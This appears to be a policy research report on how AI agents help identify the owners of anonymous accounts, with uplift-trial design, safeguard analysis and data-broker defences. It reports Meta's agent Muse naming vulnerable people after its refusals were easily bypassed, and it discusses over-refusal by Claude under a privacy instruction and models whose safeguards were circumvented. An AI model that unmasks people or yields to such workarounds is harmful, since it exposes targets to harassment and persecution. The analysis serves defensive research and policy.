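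Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which participants had the agent. Most scoring is mechanical because the correct answer is known, but someone still has to decide whether a nickname or a former surname counts. Hong and colleagues mixed both groups' samples under coded identities before assessing them. In an identification trial, everyone can submit the same short form with a name, a confidence level and two lines of evidence, so that an agent's recognisable prose is less likely to reveal who used it.

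### How many people the trial needs

Consider first whether an agent helps novices at all. Let p₁ be the success rate without the agent, p₂ the rate with it, and p̄ their average. The usual formula for the number of independent attempts in each group is:

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the agent makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, which is called 80% power. For a rise from 20% to 50%, p̄ is 35% and n is 39.

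If each person tries m accounts, the results need the same correction, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, as the investigators' answers about the same volunteer. With five accounts per person and a correlation ρ of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so each group needs 71 attempts, which takes 15 people.

Giving each person more accounts only modestly reduces the number of people needed. With ten accounts each, the factor is 2.8 and the trial needs 110 attempts per group. This lowers the number of people per group from 15 to 11, but each person has to work twice as long.

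Finding out whether novices gain *more* than experts takes a larger trial than measuring either gain alone. The result is a difference between two differences, so it includes random error from four groups instead of two. Detecting a difference of the same size takes about twice as many attempts per group, or about four times as many in total.

| What the trial should detect | Independent attempts per group | Attempts per group, five per person | People per group | People in total |
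|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent raises novices from 20% to 50% | 39 | 71 | 15 | 30 |
| Novices gain 30 points more than experts | 78 | 141 | 29 | 116 |
| Novices gain 15 points more than experts | 312 | 562 | 113 | 452 |

The increase from 30 people to 116 agrees with the rule of thumb in *Principles and Guidelines* that comparing effects between groups takes about four times the sample of a simple trial. The bottom row is the more realistic target. If novices gain 30 points, the difference would be 30 only if experts gained nothing, and it seems quite possible that experts would gain 15. A trial with 15 people per group would have a good chance of showing that agents help novices, but very little chance of showing whether novices or experts gain more.

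*Principles and Guidelines* also advises a false-alarm limit of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about AI. That would raise all these numbers by about 70%.

With 30 people per group, which allows for one dropout in each, the participants would make 600 attempts. With 50 accounts, each account would get 12 attempts, three from each group. Giving every group the same accounts prevents one group from getting an easier set, but the study would still need enough accounts, because 600 attempts on only five would mostly measure how exposed those five owners are. Paying the 60 experts for two hours per account, at the $72 an hour that Paleka and colleagues paid, would cost about $43,000. Running the agent alone three times on every account would cost at most $600 at the prices Lermen and colleagues paid.

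A crossover design, in which each person works both with and without the agent, needs fewer people because differences in ability cancel out. Gupta and colleagues had one group write a plan without the model and revise it with the model's help on a second day. Some of the improvement could have come from the extra day's work, so they also had separate groups that worked only with the model or only without it. An identification trial could randomise the order instead, but participants who have watched an agent search may copy its methods when they next work alone.

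*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports trial runs with volunteers and concludes that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense" for uplift studies, which should instead describe how AI changes what people do. That is sensible advice for a study with a dozen participants. Observing a few people in detail can explain why novices fail, but it doesn't establish that they gain less than experts. A larger trial can do both if it keeps the participants' search logs.

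### People, AI-guided people and an agent

As of December 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have measured how much AI helps people with open-source investigation or identifying anonymous accounts. Palmieri and colleagues found that the research they reviewed largely lacked evaluation by human analysts. The professional investigators in the study by Paleka and colleagues could all use AI, so their scores can't show how much it helped them.

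The nearest comparison comes from university administration. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries*, Arvan, Osterholt and colleagues (2026) built an agent to document the careers of medical researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago. As a check, they compared how well people and the agent found the researchers' online profiles, such as their institutional pages. For five researchers, a person searched without AI, and for another five, a person used a chatbot with web search and verified its suggestions. The agent searched for all ten.

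| Set | Profiles known | Found by the person | Found by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 33 | 82% | 82% |
| Person guided by AI | 46 | 85% | 76% |

The two people were looking for different researchers, so the difference between the unaided person's 82% recall and the AI-guided person's 85% doesn't show that AI improved recall. Comparing each person with the agent is a little better. The unaided person matched the agent's recall, and the AI-guided person exceeded it by nine percentage points. But that gap amounts to four profiles, and most of it came from one site that the agent couldn't query. The list of known profiles also came from the searches themselves, so a page that everyone missed didn't lower anyone's measured recall.

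The study is therefore weak evidence that a person with a chatbot can find more than an agent alone. It did not have separate groups of novices and experts, and its targets were named professionals, who had good reason to make themselves easy to find.

Two experienced staff members in the study also separately checked 507 of the agent's findings, which bears on whether experts catch an agent's errors. At least one rejected 93 of the findings, but both rejected only 31. Most of the rejected findings had poor sources or fell short of the programme's standard for an impact, and few concerned the wrong person. Even so, if two experts disagree this often, the benefit of expert checking will depend on who does it, and a trial needs enough experts to average out their differences.

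### Results from cyber security

The closest published trial to the four-group design is about hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, a US research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people in several skill tiers attempted three multi-stage security challenges. Half of the participants had access to leading AI models.

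On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for technically skilled participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for the technical group. Both results suggest that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, but most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant. If the participants had been spread evenly over four groups, the margin of error on the 13-point difference between the novice and technical gains would have been about ±30 points. The speed comparison also includes only people who finished, so if AI enabled slower participants to finish, their times would hide some of the benefit.

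AI helped novices most with the first questions in each challenge. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because it may have given people enough basic skill and motivation to continue. An identification trial could test for this by scoring intermediate steps, such as whether the right person appears on a participant's shortlist. Almost nobody completed the harder challenges, with or without AI, so they provided almost no information about whether novices or experts gain more.

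The result was out of date within a month of publication. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved every one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20, whereas people using 2025 chatbots had been given eight hours. The researchers gave Claude Code simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge and intervened mainly when a process got stuck.

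This is the pattern that levelling predicts, since an agent that solves everything alone leaves an expert nothing to add. However, Sperisen and colleagues didn't recruit new novices to use the agent, and they acknowledge that some people may still find it daunting to install. The follow-up also shows that agent-alone runs are worth including, because they cost very little and researchers can repeat them whenever a new model comes out, without another year of recruiting.

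A large hacking contest suggests that AI amplifies existing skill. In NeuroGrid, a three-day competition run by Hack The Box, experienced teams benefited more from AI than less-skilled ones, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The analysis covers 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight and 958 that didn't. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says this may be the largest controlled dataset of its kind, but teams registered in one category or the other and weren't randomly assigned. Teams able to connect an agent to the contest may have been better to begin with. Hack The Box also sells security training, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that human skill still matters.

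### Results from biology

Hong and colleagues ran the most carefully controlled of these trials over eight weeks in summer 2025. Participants with little laboratory experience tried to complete a series of biology procedures without human guidance. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core procedures (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

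The researchers had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without it, for which 150 people would have been enough. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would have taken about 320 people per group. Experts and professional forecasters had also predicted much higher success than the trial found. The 20% baseline in the identification example is also a guess, and researchers should replace it with a pilot result before they recruit for the full study.

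Results on the intermediate steps were more informative than final success. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, although the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6. They designed the analysis behind that estimate after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

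Every participant was a novice, so the trial couldn't compare novices with experts. Within that narrow range, neither prior biology experience nor prior AI experience clearly changed the benefit. People who used the models more didn't do better on the cell-culture task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result with biology problems that participants could solve at a computer. Among 57 novices, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. They describe this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, or 12 percentage points. Ten of the participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, so part of the study was not randomised.

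Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. People often call this levelling, but it doesn't show that novices gain more from AI than experts do, because no experts worked with AI. Experts might have gained just as much. The experts who were tested also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On one test, novices with AI scored 25%, experts 33% and the models alone 49%. This resembles the pattern in which novices misuse a strong agent, and the researchers suspect that participants relied on the models too little. Of the participants, 83% tried to verify the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. An agent that plans its own searches leaves fewer such decisions to the user, so novices' results might fall less far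 below what the agent achieves alone.

### Why identification may be different

A novice can give an agent a hacking challenge and keep trying until something works, but has no similar way to tell when an agent has named the wrong person. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI who reported complete confidence were right only about 45% of the time. Skill at checking answers may therefore matter more in identification than in hacking, which would favour experts.

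Laboratory work takes manual skills that are hard to learn from text, whereas nearly everyone already knows how to search the web. Agents may therefore help novices identify people more than they helped Hong's participants in the laboratory.

Paid participants also differ from real attackers. They try to identify strangers in a fixed time, while a classmate or former partner may know facts that no agent can find and may keep trying for weeks. A novice with this private knowledge and an agent could be more successful than an expert who has only the agent.

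Whether novices or experts gain more may also depend on the account. If the account reveals a lot, an agent could succeed no matter who uses it, which would produce levelling. If the clues are sparse and several people fit, success could depend on an expert's judgement about which candidates to reject. A trial with only easy accounts would then support levelling, while one with only hard accounts would support amplification. Researchers should therefore choose accounts across a range of difficulty, grade them beforehand, and report both groups' gains for each grade.

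## Safeguards at AI providers and how far they raise an attacker's cost

AI providers can train their models to refuse to identify people, restrict what the models can search, watch for misuse and ban the users responsible. These safeguards make an attacker's work harder, but they also obstruct journalists, fraud investigators and people who want to know how easily a stranger could identify them.

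### How to test a safeguard

A good test compares the cost per correct identification, K, with and without the safeguard, using the same model and the same accounts. Usually only the developer can run the version without it. Lermen and colleagues used existing frontier agents, so the $1 to $4 they paid per attempt already included the effect of the safeguards in place in early 2026. Outsiders can't tell how much lower it would have been without them.

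The test also needs an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and changes method in response. Developers could describe the safeguard to a team of testers, give them 40 hours to get around it, and then measure K on accounts the team hasn't seen. The 40 hours count as a set-up cost, which matters far more to an attacker with one target than to one with thousands.

Attackers can also switch to another company's model, a model on their own computer or a human investigator, so a safeguard can't raise K above the cost of the cheapest alternative. In the earlier invented example, a correct identification cost $37 with an agent and $525 with an investigator. If a second agent with no safeguards could do it for $50, even a perfect block on the first would raise the attacker's cost by only $13.

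K doesn't measure how safeguards affect legitimate users, so testers have to measure that separately. Suppose 5% of requests to identify an account's owner come from people who mean harm. A model that refuses 90% of these requests, whoever makes them, blocks 45 harmful requests in every 1,000, along with 855 legitimate ones. Some legitimate users, such as newspapers, can hire an investigator instead, but someone hiding from a violent former partner may not have $525 to find out whether their account is safe.

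### Refusals

Several leading developers have rules against this kind of use. Meta's terms forbid using its AI services to violate people's privacy or conduct surveillance, as Antipov notes, and the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Anthropic refuses to allow surveillance with its models. These rules give a company grounds to ban a user, but they raise an attacker's cost only if the model or the company's staff enforce them.

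That enforcement can be uneven, as a test of Meta's agent Muse showed. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 as a personal assistant that books travel, sends email and shops for its user. Journalists spent two days asking it to find members of vulnerable groups, including undocumented immigrants, transgender teachers and Iranian dissidents. According to Antipov, each request produced between 10 and 100 accounts, in some cases with a full name or an employer. Muse also named a person whose identity news outlets had withheld for fear of persecution. It sometimes refused because of the risk of profiling or harassment, but the journalists got past these refusals with very little effort, and Muse suggested further ways to search.

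In the test, the refusals added almost nothing to the journalists' costs. The test wasn't designed to measure a success rate, and Antipov doesn't say how many of the names were right. Muse also runs in an isolated virtual machine, and a second agent has to ask the user's permission before sensitive actions, but these measures protect the user rather than the strangers Muse searches for.

Other assistants refuse more often. Lin, Pi and colleagues found in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation* that Claude and ChatGPT's Deep Research often refused to compile a profile of a named person. The researchers then built their own system, which started from a name and assembled a surprisingly rich profile from public traces. They don't report how often the assistants refused or what the system cost, so nobody can calculate K from their results. Every target was a team member who had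 agreed to take part, so the refusals blocked people checking their own exposure. The researchers' replacement system suggests that a skilled attacker could build one too.

An exception for users checking whether their own accounts can be identified could reduce that burden. The user might post a code from the account to prove they control it, and the agent would then try to identify its owner. An abusive partner with the victim's password would also pass this check, though someone who has the password often already knows whose account it is.

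Other tests from 2026 concern stalking. Mehrotra (2026), in *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts*, reported in October that such prompts could lead chatbots to help stalkers spy on their victims. NYU Tandon's *AI Chatbots Often Give Unsafe or Incomplete Advice to Survivors* covers a study of the help that chatbots give to people with spyware on their phone, an ex who tracks their location or an abuser who controls their accounts. A model that refused every request related to stalking would also refuse to help these people. In both reports, the stalker already knows the victim, so they provide little evidence of how often a chatbot would refuse to unmask a stranger.

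A refusal rate can exaggerate how well a model protects people. If a model refuses a request nine times in ten, more or less at random, its refusal rate is 90%, but an attacker can repeat the request until the model answers. Testers should run each request several times and count the target as protected only if the model refuses every time. They should also report the result for the most permissive model available, because attackers can choose between models, and refusal rates in *Profiling for Pennies* ranged from zero to 97%.

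A deeper problem is that much of the work looks harmless. A recruiter or a librarian might ask for any single step of Lermen and colleagues' closed-pool system, such as extracting facts from posts or comparing a shortlist. A model given only one step has no good reason to refuse it, and refusing every such step would make the model useless for ordinary research. Refusal therefore works best when users state their purpose openly, which an experienced attacker doesn't need to do. In published studies, Li had to get around a model's safeguards to identify interviewed scientists, but Lermen and colleagues later attacked the same interviews without needing Li's workaround.

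This is a strong argument against relying on refusals alone, but many attackers are inexperienced. A teenager who has just lost an argument may ask the model outright to identify the other person, and give up when it refuses. The share of attackers who behave this way is unknown, but a trial could measure it by recording what novices do after the first refusal.

Paleka and colleagues had an agent investigate volunteers, then asked them whether an AI assistant should profile someone. According to 爱范儿, 42% thought it should usually refuse and 14% thought it should usually help. The other 44% presumably wanted something in between or had no opinion. People who volunteer to be profiled may be more relaxed about it than most, but these volunteers had also just read what an agent could find out about them.

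### Privacy instructions

A company that deploys a model can add instructions that the model reads before every conversation. Ko and colleagues used InferLink, their benchmark of invented records, to test an instruction not to link anonymous records to people. The table shows how often each model linked records to the right person, and its task-completion score, before and after they added the instruction.

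| Request | Model | Linked the person | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 0.82 → 0.75 |
| | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | o4-mini | 48% → 7% | 0.73 → 0.63 |
| | GPT-5 | 85% → 0% | 0.85 → 0.79 |
| | Claude 4.5 | 92% → 7% | 0.98 → 0.82 |
| Find this customer | o4-mini | 72% → 20% | 0.77 → 0.60 |
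| | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

A privacy instruction worked best in ordinary analysis, where nobody was trying to identify anyone. With the instruction, Claude 4.5 linked the person to an identity in about four of 60 cases, down from 46, and its task score fell only slightly. Such an instruction can largely prevent accidental identification because the user has no reason to resist it.

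When the user named a customer, the instruction cut linkage to near zero for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, but Claude's task score fell by more than half. Ko and colleagues attribute this to over-refusal, because Claude also stopped doing legitimate work that involved comparing the two tables. In their example of such a request, the user suspects a customer of posting anonymous reviews to boost a product's ratings. A fraud investigator would have reason to ask this, but a stalker could ask for much the same thing. GPT-5 made the link in only one of 60 cases and still scored 0.82, so a model can apparently withhold the identity and do most of the work that counts as useful on the benchmark. That may not be enough for an investigator who needs to know which customer wrote the reviews.

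The near-zero figures overstate the effect on an attacker's cost. With 60 cases, one success is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. If each attempt costs the same whether or not it succeeds, GPT-5's drop from 51 links to one makes each link 51 times as expensive, but an attacker would switch models. The best model before the instruction was Claude 4.5, with 59 links out of 60, and the best afterwards was o4-mini, with 12. For an attacker who could use any of the three at the same price, the cost per link rose about fivefold.

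Even that assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt. Ko and colleagues generated the user's messages in advance, so nobody in the experiment tried something else after a refusal. An attacker who builds an agent on a company's API may also write the system prompt and can leave this instruction out. To protect against that attacker, the company has to train the behaviour into the model, which would extend the loss of usefulness to everyone who builds on it.

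### Limits on search tools

A company can also restrict what its agent may look up. It could cap the number of searches per task, block sites that sell home addresses, or keep private individuals out of the results. Antipov reports that Meta's agent, Muse, could search posts on Facebook and Instagram, which outside assistants can't do to the same extent because Meta offers no general tool for searching posts. This access gave Muse an advantage over competitors' agents, but Meta could remove it without affecting unrelated tasks such as booking flights.

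A cap on searches mainly protects people who left few clues, because they take more searches to identify. Suppose an agent finds the right person within 20 searches for half of the accounts it can identify and needs up to 200 for the rest. A cap of 20 would halve its recall, but attempts would also become cheaper, so an attacker who would accept any victim might pay about the same per correct name.

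Blocking particular sources has a clearer effect, because it removes evidence for everyone who relies on the company's search tool. It also harms legitimate users the most. A person checking their own exposure needs to know what the blocked sites contain, and a report from an agent that can't search those sites could falsely reassure them.

Search limits don't cover two methods of identification. The agent that Paleka and colleagues built also used technical traces that a search engine wouldn't list. Some models can name the author of a text without searching, as Fable 5.2 did for 55% of the anonymous conference reviews. Only the model's training or a check on its answers could prevent that. The same is true of Grok giving out the performer's legal name, if the name came from memory.

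### Monitoring and account bans

Each step of an identification may look harmless, but an AI provider can see many steps together. A user who summarises one account's posts and then searches for a person who fits could have many reasons for doing so. If they do this for 300 members of the same forum in an afternoon, they are very unlikely to be checking how easily they could be identified themselves.

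Companies do act on such patterns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes banning accounts linked to the Chinese government that used ChatGPT to plan surveillance, profile particular targets and research critics. Monitoring can also cover agents that other firms have built. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that almost all agents outside China depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so just three companies could monitor them. But each company sees only the requests that reach its own model, so work spread across several companies is harder to recognise.

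A ban costs an attacker the price of a new account. Bans therefore add A/(m × r) to the cost of each correct identification, where *A* is that price, *m* is the number of targets an account can be used on before it is banned, and *r* is the share of targets the attacker correctly identifies. If an account costs $20 and is banned after 50 targets, and the attacker identifies 30% of targets, bans add $1.33 per correct identification. Banning after five targets would raise this to about $13. Bans add no cost for an attacker with only one target, who finishes before any pattern appears.

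Faster bans also catch more innocent people. Suppose 100 of a company's million users are unmasking people, and its monitoring flags 90 of them along with 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1,000 innocent users, or 11 for every attacker flagged. Reviewing all 1,090 accounts at ten minutes each would take about 180 hours, which a large company could manage. Banning them automatically would be cheaper, but many of the 1,000 would be journalists, fraud investigators and researchers, whose work looks most like an attacker's. Monitoring also requires the company to analyse its customers' conversations, which reduces the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong.

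### Identity checks

Bans do little if an attacker can open a new account in two minutes, so they have more effect when accounts are hard to replace. If a company asks for identity documents and a convincing replacement account costs $500 instead of $20, a ban after every 50 targets adds $33 to each correct identification, which nearly doubles the $37 in the example. A ban after every five adds $333. Identity checks also do little unless the company monitors what customers are doing.

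Identity checks may also deter someone acting out of anger, whom the police could easily trace afterwards. They are less likely to stop a private investigator with a registered business, or a government that can act through a contractor. Some of the contractors and spyware vendors that Anthropic caught using Claude could presumably have proved they were real companies.

Requiring identity documents would burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous. A dissident who wanted to test whether a pseudonymous account could be traced would have to give a company both the account and a passport. If the company lost that data or had to hand it over to a government, whoever received it could easily link the account to the dissident. A narrower rule would require documents only from customers who want to run many searches about people, and would let anyone check a single account that they control.

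### Open-weight models

None of these safeguards applies to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. That person can remove the model's refusals, write its instructions and choose its search tools, and no company sees the conversation or can cut off their access.

The simulated romance scams in *Cheap Date?* show that an attacker can still succeed with open models when hosted models are well protected. The paper tested 19 models in 190 runs with fictional victims. In 21 runs, the agent emailed a request for a bank transfer with payment details, according to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026). All 21 used open models. The average success rate of 11% understates the danger, because a criminal would use whichever model worked best. If each model had ten runs, at least three open models must have succeeded. Ten failures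 would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, so they wouldn't establish that any one closed model is safe.

Identification differs from the scam in two ways. First, hosted models resisted the scam, but hosted agents have named Hacker News users and found Muse's pseudonymous targets, so people who want to unmask someone have had less need to switch to open models. Second, a scammer's agent mainly has to write convincing messages, while an investigator's agent has to weigh thin evidence and search the live web. Open models may be much worse at that. Without searching, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named only 5% of the conference reviewers, far fewer than Fable 5.2. In the AutoProfiler experiment, however, a well-designed system brought an open model to within six percentage points of GPT-4 at identifying celebrities.

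Even a mediocre open model would limit what safeguards can achieve. Suppose one costs $3 per attempt, like the hosted agent in the example, but names only 15% of people correctly instead of 30%, with the same 10% of wrong names and $20 checks. Its cost per correct identification is:

K = (3 + 20 × 0.25) / 0.15 ≈ $53

If every hosted model became unusable for this purpose, an attacker would have to use the open model, and the cost would rise from $37 to $53, still about a tenth of the investigator's $525. The investigator would be cheaper only if the open model correctly named no more than about one person in a hundred.

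For an attacker with one particular target, the chance of success would fall from 30% to 15%. Safeguards on hosted models would then protect half of the people such attackers could otherwise have identified, but only until an open model matched the hosted ones.

When an attacker runs a model privately, the agent still has to send queries to search engines, social networks and data sellers, all of which can see the queries and limit or refuse them.

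### Which attackers the safeguards stop

No experiment has tested these safeguards against all four of the attacker profiles, so the ratings below are judgements based on the costs above.

| Safeguard | Lone novice | Crowd | Hired professional | State or company at scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Useful: some will give up | Weak: one member's answer serves everyone | Weak: can do a refused step by hand | Weak: one workaround serves thousands of targets |
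| Privacy instructions | Useful in consumer apps | Useful until someone builds a tool without them | Weak | Very weak: builds its own system |
| Search limits | Useful: has few other sources | Weak: members search by hand | Weak: has paid databases | Weak: has its own records |
| Monitoring and bans | Weak: finishes too early | Weak: many people make a few requests each | Weak: few targets, and looks like legitimate work | Useful while it depends on hosted models |
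| Identity checks | Useful: easy to trace | Moderate: needs one willing member | Weak: has a real business | Moderate: slows replacement of banned accounts |

Safeguards affect lone novices more than any other attackers, and lone novices also gain the most if agents turn out to narrow the skill gap with experts. A company that can provide only modest protection should probably start with this group, using refusals that hold up when a user persists. Monitoring is the main safeguard that becomes more effective as the number of targets grows, but an organisation with thousands of targets also has the most to gain from setting up an open model instead.

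### Testing models before release

爱范儿 reports that Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a priority for preventing misuse, and to test models for this ability before release, as the companies do for cyber attack skills. It is unclear whether any leading developer does so. Outsiders would often be unable to tell, because many agents come with little safety information, according to the University of Cambridge's index. Web-browsing agents, which are especially relevant here, had the highest rate of missing information, at 64%.

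Cyber skills are easier to test than identification because a developer can immediately see whether a model has broken into a computer. A practical test of identification could use invented people, whom a developer can reuse as often as it likes, and a smaller set of volunteers' accounts to check that the results hold for real people.

The developer would run the new model and its predecessor on the same accounts, with the same search tools, and report recall at a fixed precision and the cost per correct name. Running each model with and without its refusals would show what it can do and how much the safeguards add to an attacker's cost. The developer should also decide in advance which result would trigger stronger protection. For example, it could require identity checks for large-scale searching if the cost per correct name, including the cost of verifying names, fell below $20 at 90%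 precision. The exact figure would be arbitrary, but setting it before the test makes a bad result harder to explain away.

A test before release can miss later gains, because people build better agents around a model and connect it to new sources of data. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the test every few months and tighten the safeguards if the cost of identifying someone has fallen. An open-weight model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it, so its developer should test it before release with the refusals removed and with the best search tools available, since a determined attacker will use it that way.

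## Defences at platforms, data brokers and users

Platforms, data brokers and users can all reduce the number of posts and records that an AI agent can find. An attacker can avoid one AI provider's safeguards by switching models, but no model can find a post or record if no copy exists, so these defences hinder every agent, including one that runs on the attacker's own computer. Researchers have measured the effect on the cost per correct identification (K) for hardly any of these defences.

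### Limits on collecting posts

A platform can limit how many pages a visitor opens per day, close the tools that let programs download posts in bulk, and forbid scraping (automated copying) in its terms. No published experiment appears to have measured how much these restrictions raise K.

Suppose a forum has 89,000 accounts, about as many as the Hacker News pool that Lermen and colleagues searched. Each account's posts fill ten pages, and the forum limits each login to 1,000 pages a day. Identifying the owner of one particular account requires opening ten pages, which any limit that ordinary readers would tolerate will allow. Matching a list of named people against the whole forum requires opening 890,000 pages, which would take almost two and a half years from a single login.

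An adaptive attacker would open more logins. With 90 logins at $20 each, the attacker could copy the forum in ten days for $1,800. The attacker would pay this only once, so it would add about $4 per correct match if there were 445 of them, as in the LinkedIn experiment. If the platform checked identities and a login cost $500, the set-up would add about $100 per match. Anyone who later obtained the copy would avoid most of the set-up cost.

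Limits on bulk access therefore hinder mass matching more than attempts to identify the person behind one account. They also hinder a stalker who knows a person's name and wants to find their secret account, because the stalker has to search the whole forum and can't spread the cost over hundreds of targets. If the $1,800 search has a 45% chance of success, each correct identification costs $4,000 on average. The protection disappears if the forum's own search box or an outside search engine can narrow down the candidate accounts.

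Bans on scraping mainly restrict people who choose to follow them. Narayanan and Shmatikov followed the Internet Movie Database's terms, but a harasser would have ignored them. The bans also make it harder for researchers to measure the threat.

### Hiding and expiring old posts

A platform can also delete posts after a set time or stop listing a user's past posts on their profile. If each identifying fact rules out nine in ten of the remaining candidates and a user reveals one such fact a year, eight years of posts narrow 100 million people to one. If only the last two years of posts were available, a million people would still match.

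Existing measurements suggest that deleting posts could make users much harder to match. In the film-discussion test, recall rose steeply with the number of films a user had mentioned in both places. But heavy posters may be more distinctive in other ways, so deleting most of their posts might not make them as hard to match as light posters.

Deleting posts after a set time protects best against an attacker who becomes interested late, such as someone who loses an argument and then starts reading the other person's history. It does little against a company that copies posts as they appear. Hiding the history on a profile page is weaker still, because the posts remain in their threads under the same name. A platform could give users a new name in each thread, but regular members could not then build a reputation, and some models can identify an author from a single text.

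Readers lose the most, since an eight-year-old answer about a rare illness may be the best one available. Lermen and colleagues note that earlier research on structured data, such as tables of ratings, found that withholding the data was generally the only effective protection. They think text deserves similar reconsideration, but acknowledge that text is what makes online communities valuable.

### Deletion by data brokers

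Data brokers, including people-search sites, collect and sell personal data. An attacker can use their records to find candidates who fit a profile, or to find the home of someone they have already identified.

Until recently, people had to ask each broker separately to delete their data. In January 2026 California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, launched the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which sends one free request to every registered broker. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), DROP converts each identifier, such as an email address or phone number, into a scrambled code called a hash. Brokers do the same with their own records and compare the codes, so neither side has to hand over a readable list. Since 1 August, brokers have had to collect requests at least every 45 days and delete the records that match. If a broker acquires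 the data again, it has to delete them again, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here* points out.

By early October, 550,000 Californians had signed up for DROP. For 99% of them, at least one broker had deleted their data, and for 70%, 100 or more brokers had done so, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). In November the agency's director put the average at more than 200 deletions per user (Smalley, 2026, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*). By then DROP had over 600,000 users, about 1.5% of the state's population.

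The brokers report these figures themselves. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a series on the blog of a company with its own privacy app, points out that a broker can correctly report a record as deleted and still keep exempt data and backup copies. Information from public records and anything the person gave the broker directly are exempt. If an identifier matches several people, the broker may keep the data but can't sell them. If the user forgets to list an old email address, the broker may find no match.

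California can fine a broker $200 a day for each deletion request it fails to process, and audits begin in 2028, according to Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. In theory, a broker that ignored 600,000 requests would owe $120 million a day. The known penalties are much smaller. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports a fine of $36,400 for registering late, or 182 days at $200 a day. Brokers have also filed incorrect registration details, according to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026).

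DROP covers only data brokers, but a separate California law will close part of that gap. From January 2027, people will be able to make an ordinary business delete not only the data it collected from them but also the data it obtained from third parties (CalPrivacy, *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights*, 2026).

### Tests of paid removal services

Paid services send deletion requests for customers, including people outside California. For Consumer Reports' *Data Defense*, testers signed 28 volunteers up for seven services in 2023 and filed requests by hand for another four volunteers. They then checked 13 people-search sites themselves.

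| Method | Yearly price | Profiles gone after four months |
|---|---|---|
| All seven services together | $20–$249 | 35% (117 of 332) |
| Best service | $249 | 68% |
| Cheapest service | $20 | 65% |
| Worst service | $120 | 4% |
| Requests by hand | Free | 70% (33 of 47) |

Higher-priced services did not reliably get better results, but each service had only four customers, so small differences mean little. The testers excluded people with very common surnames and gave the services limited information. They also didn't answer the services' follow-up questions, which probably makes the services look worse than they are, and never checked whether deleted profiles came back, which may make them look better.

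Every customer of the seven services still had at least one profile online at the end, and an attacker needs only one. The volunteers started with about 12 profiles each. If each profile had an independent 70% chance of removal, all 12 would disappear for only 1.4% of people. A 50% chance of removing all 12 would require a 94% success rate per profile.

In *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), 71 Americans, mostly students, each used one of four services for a month. Of the records the services found, they removed 48.2%, but participants recognised only 41.1% of the records found as their own. The rest concerned other people, such as someone with the same name. If the services removed participants' own records and other people's at the same rate, for every 100 records they found, they removed about 20 that belonged to the customer.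 The 48.2% isn't comparable with Consumer Reports' 35%, because it leaves out profiles the services failed to find.

He and colleagues also found that 72% of the brokers on removal services' lists had not registered with any of the four US states that require it. DROP's requests go only to brokers registered in California, so a paid service may reach some sites that DROP can't. But the customer has to give another company their name, email address and city, and services that cover more brokers tend to ask for more personal details.

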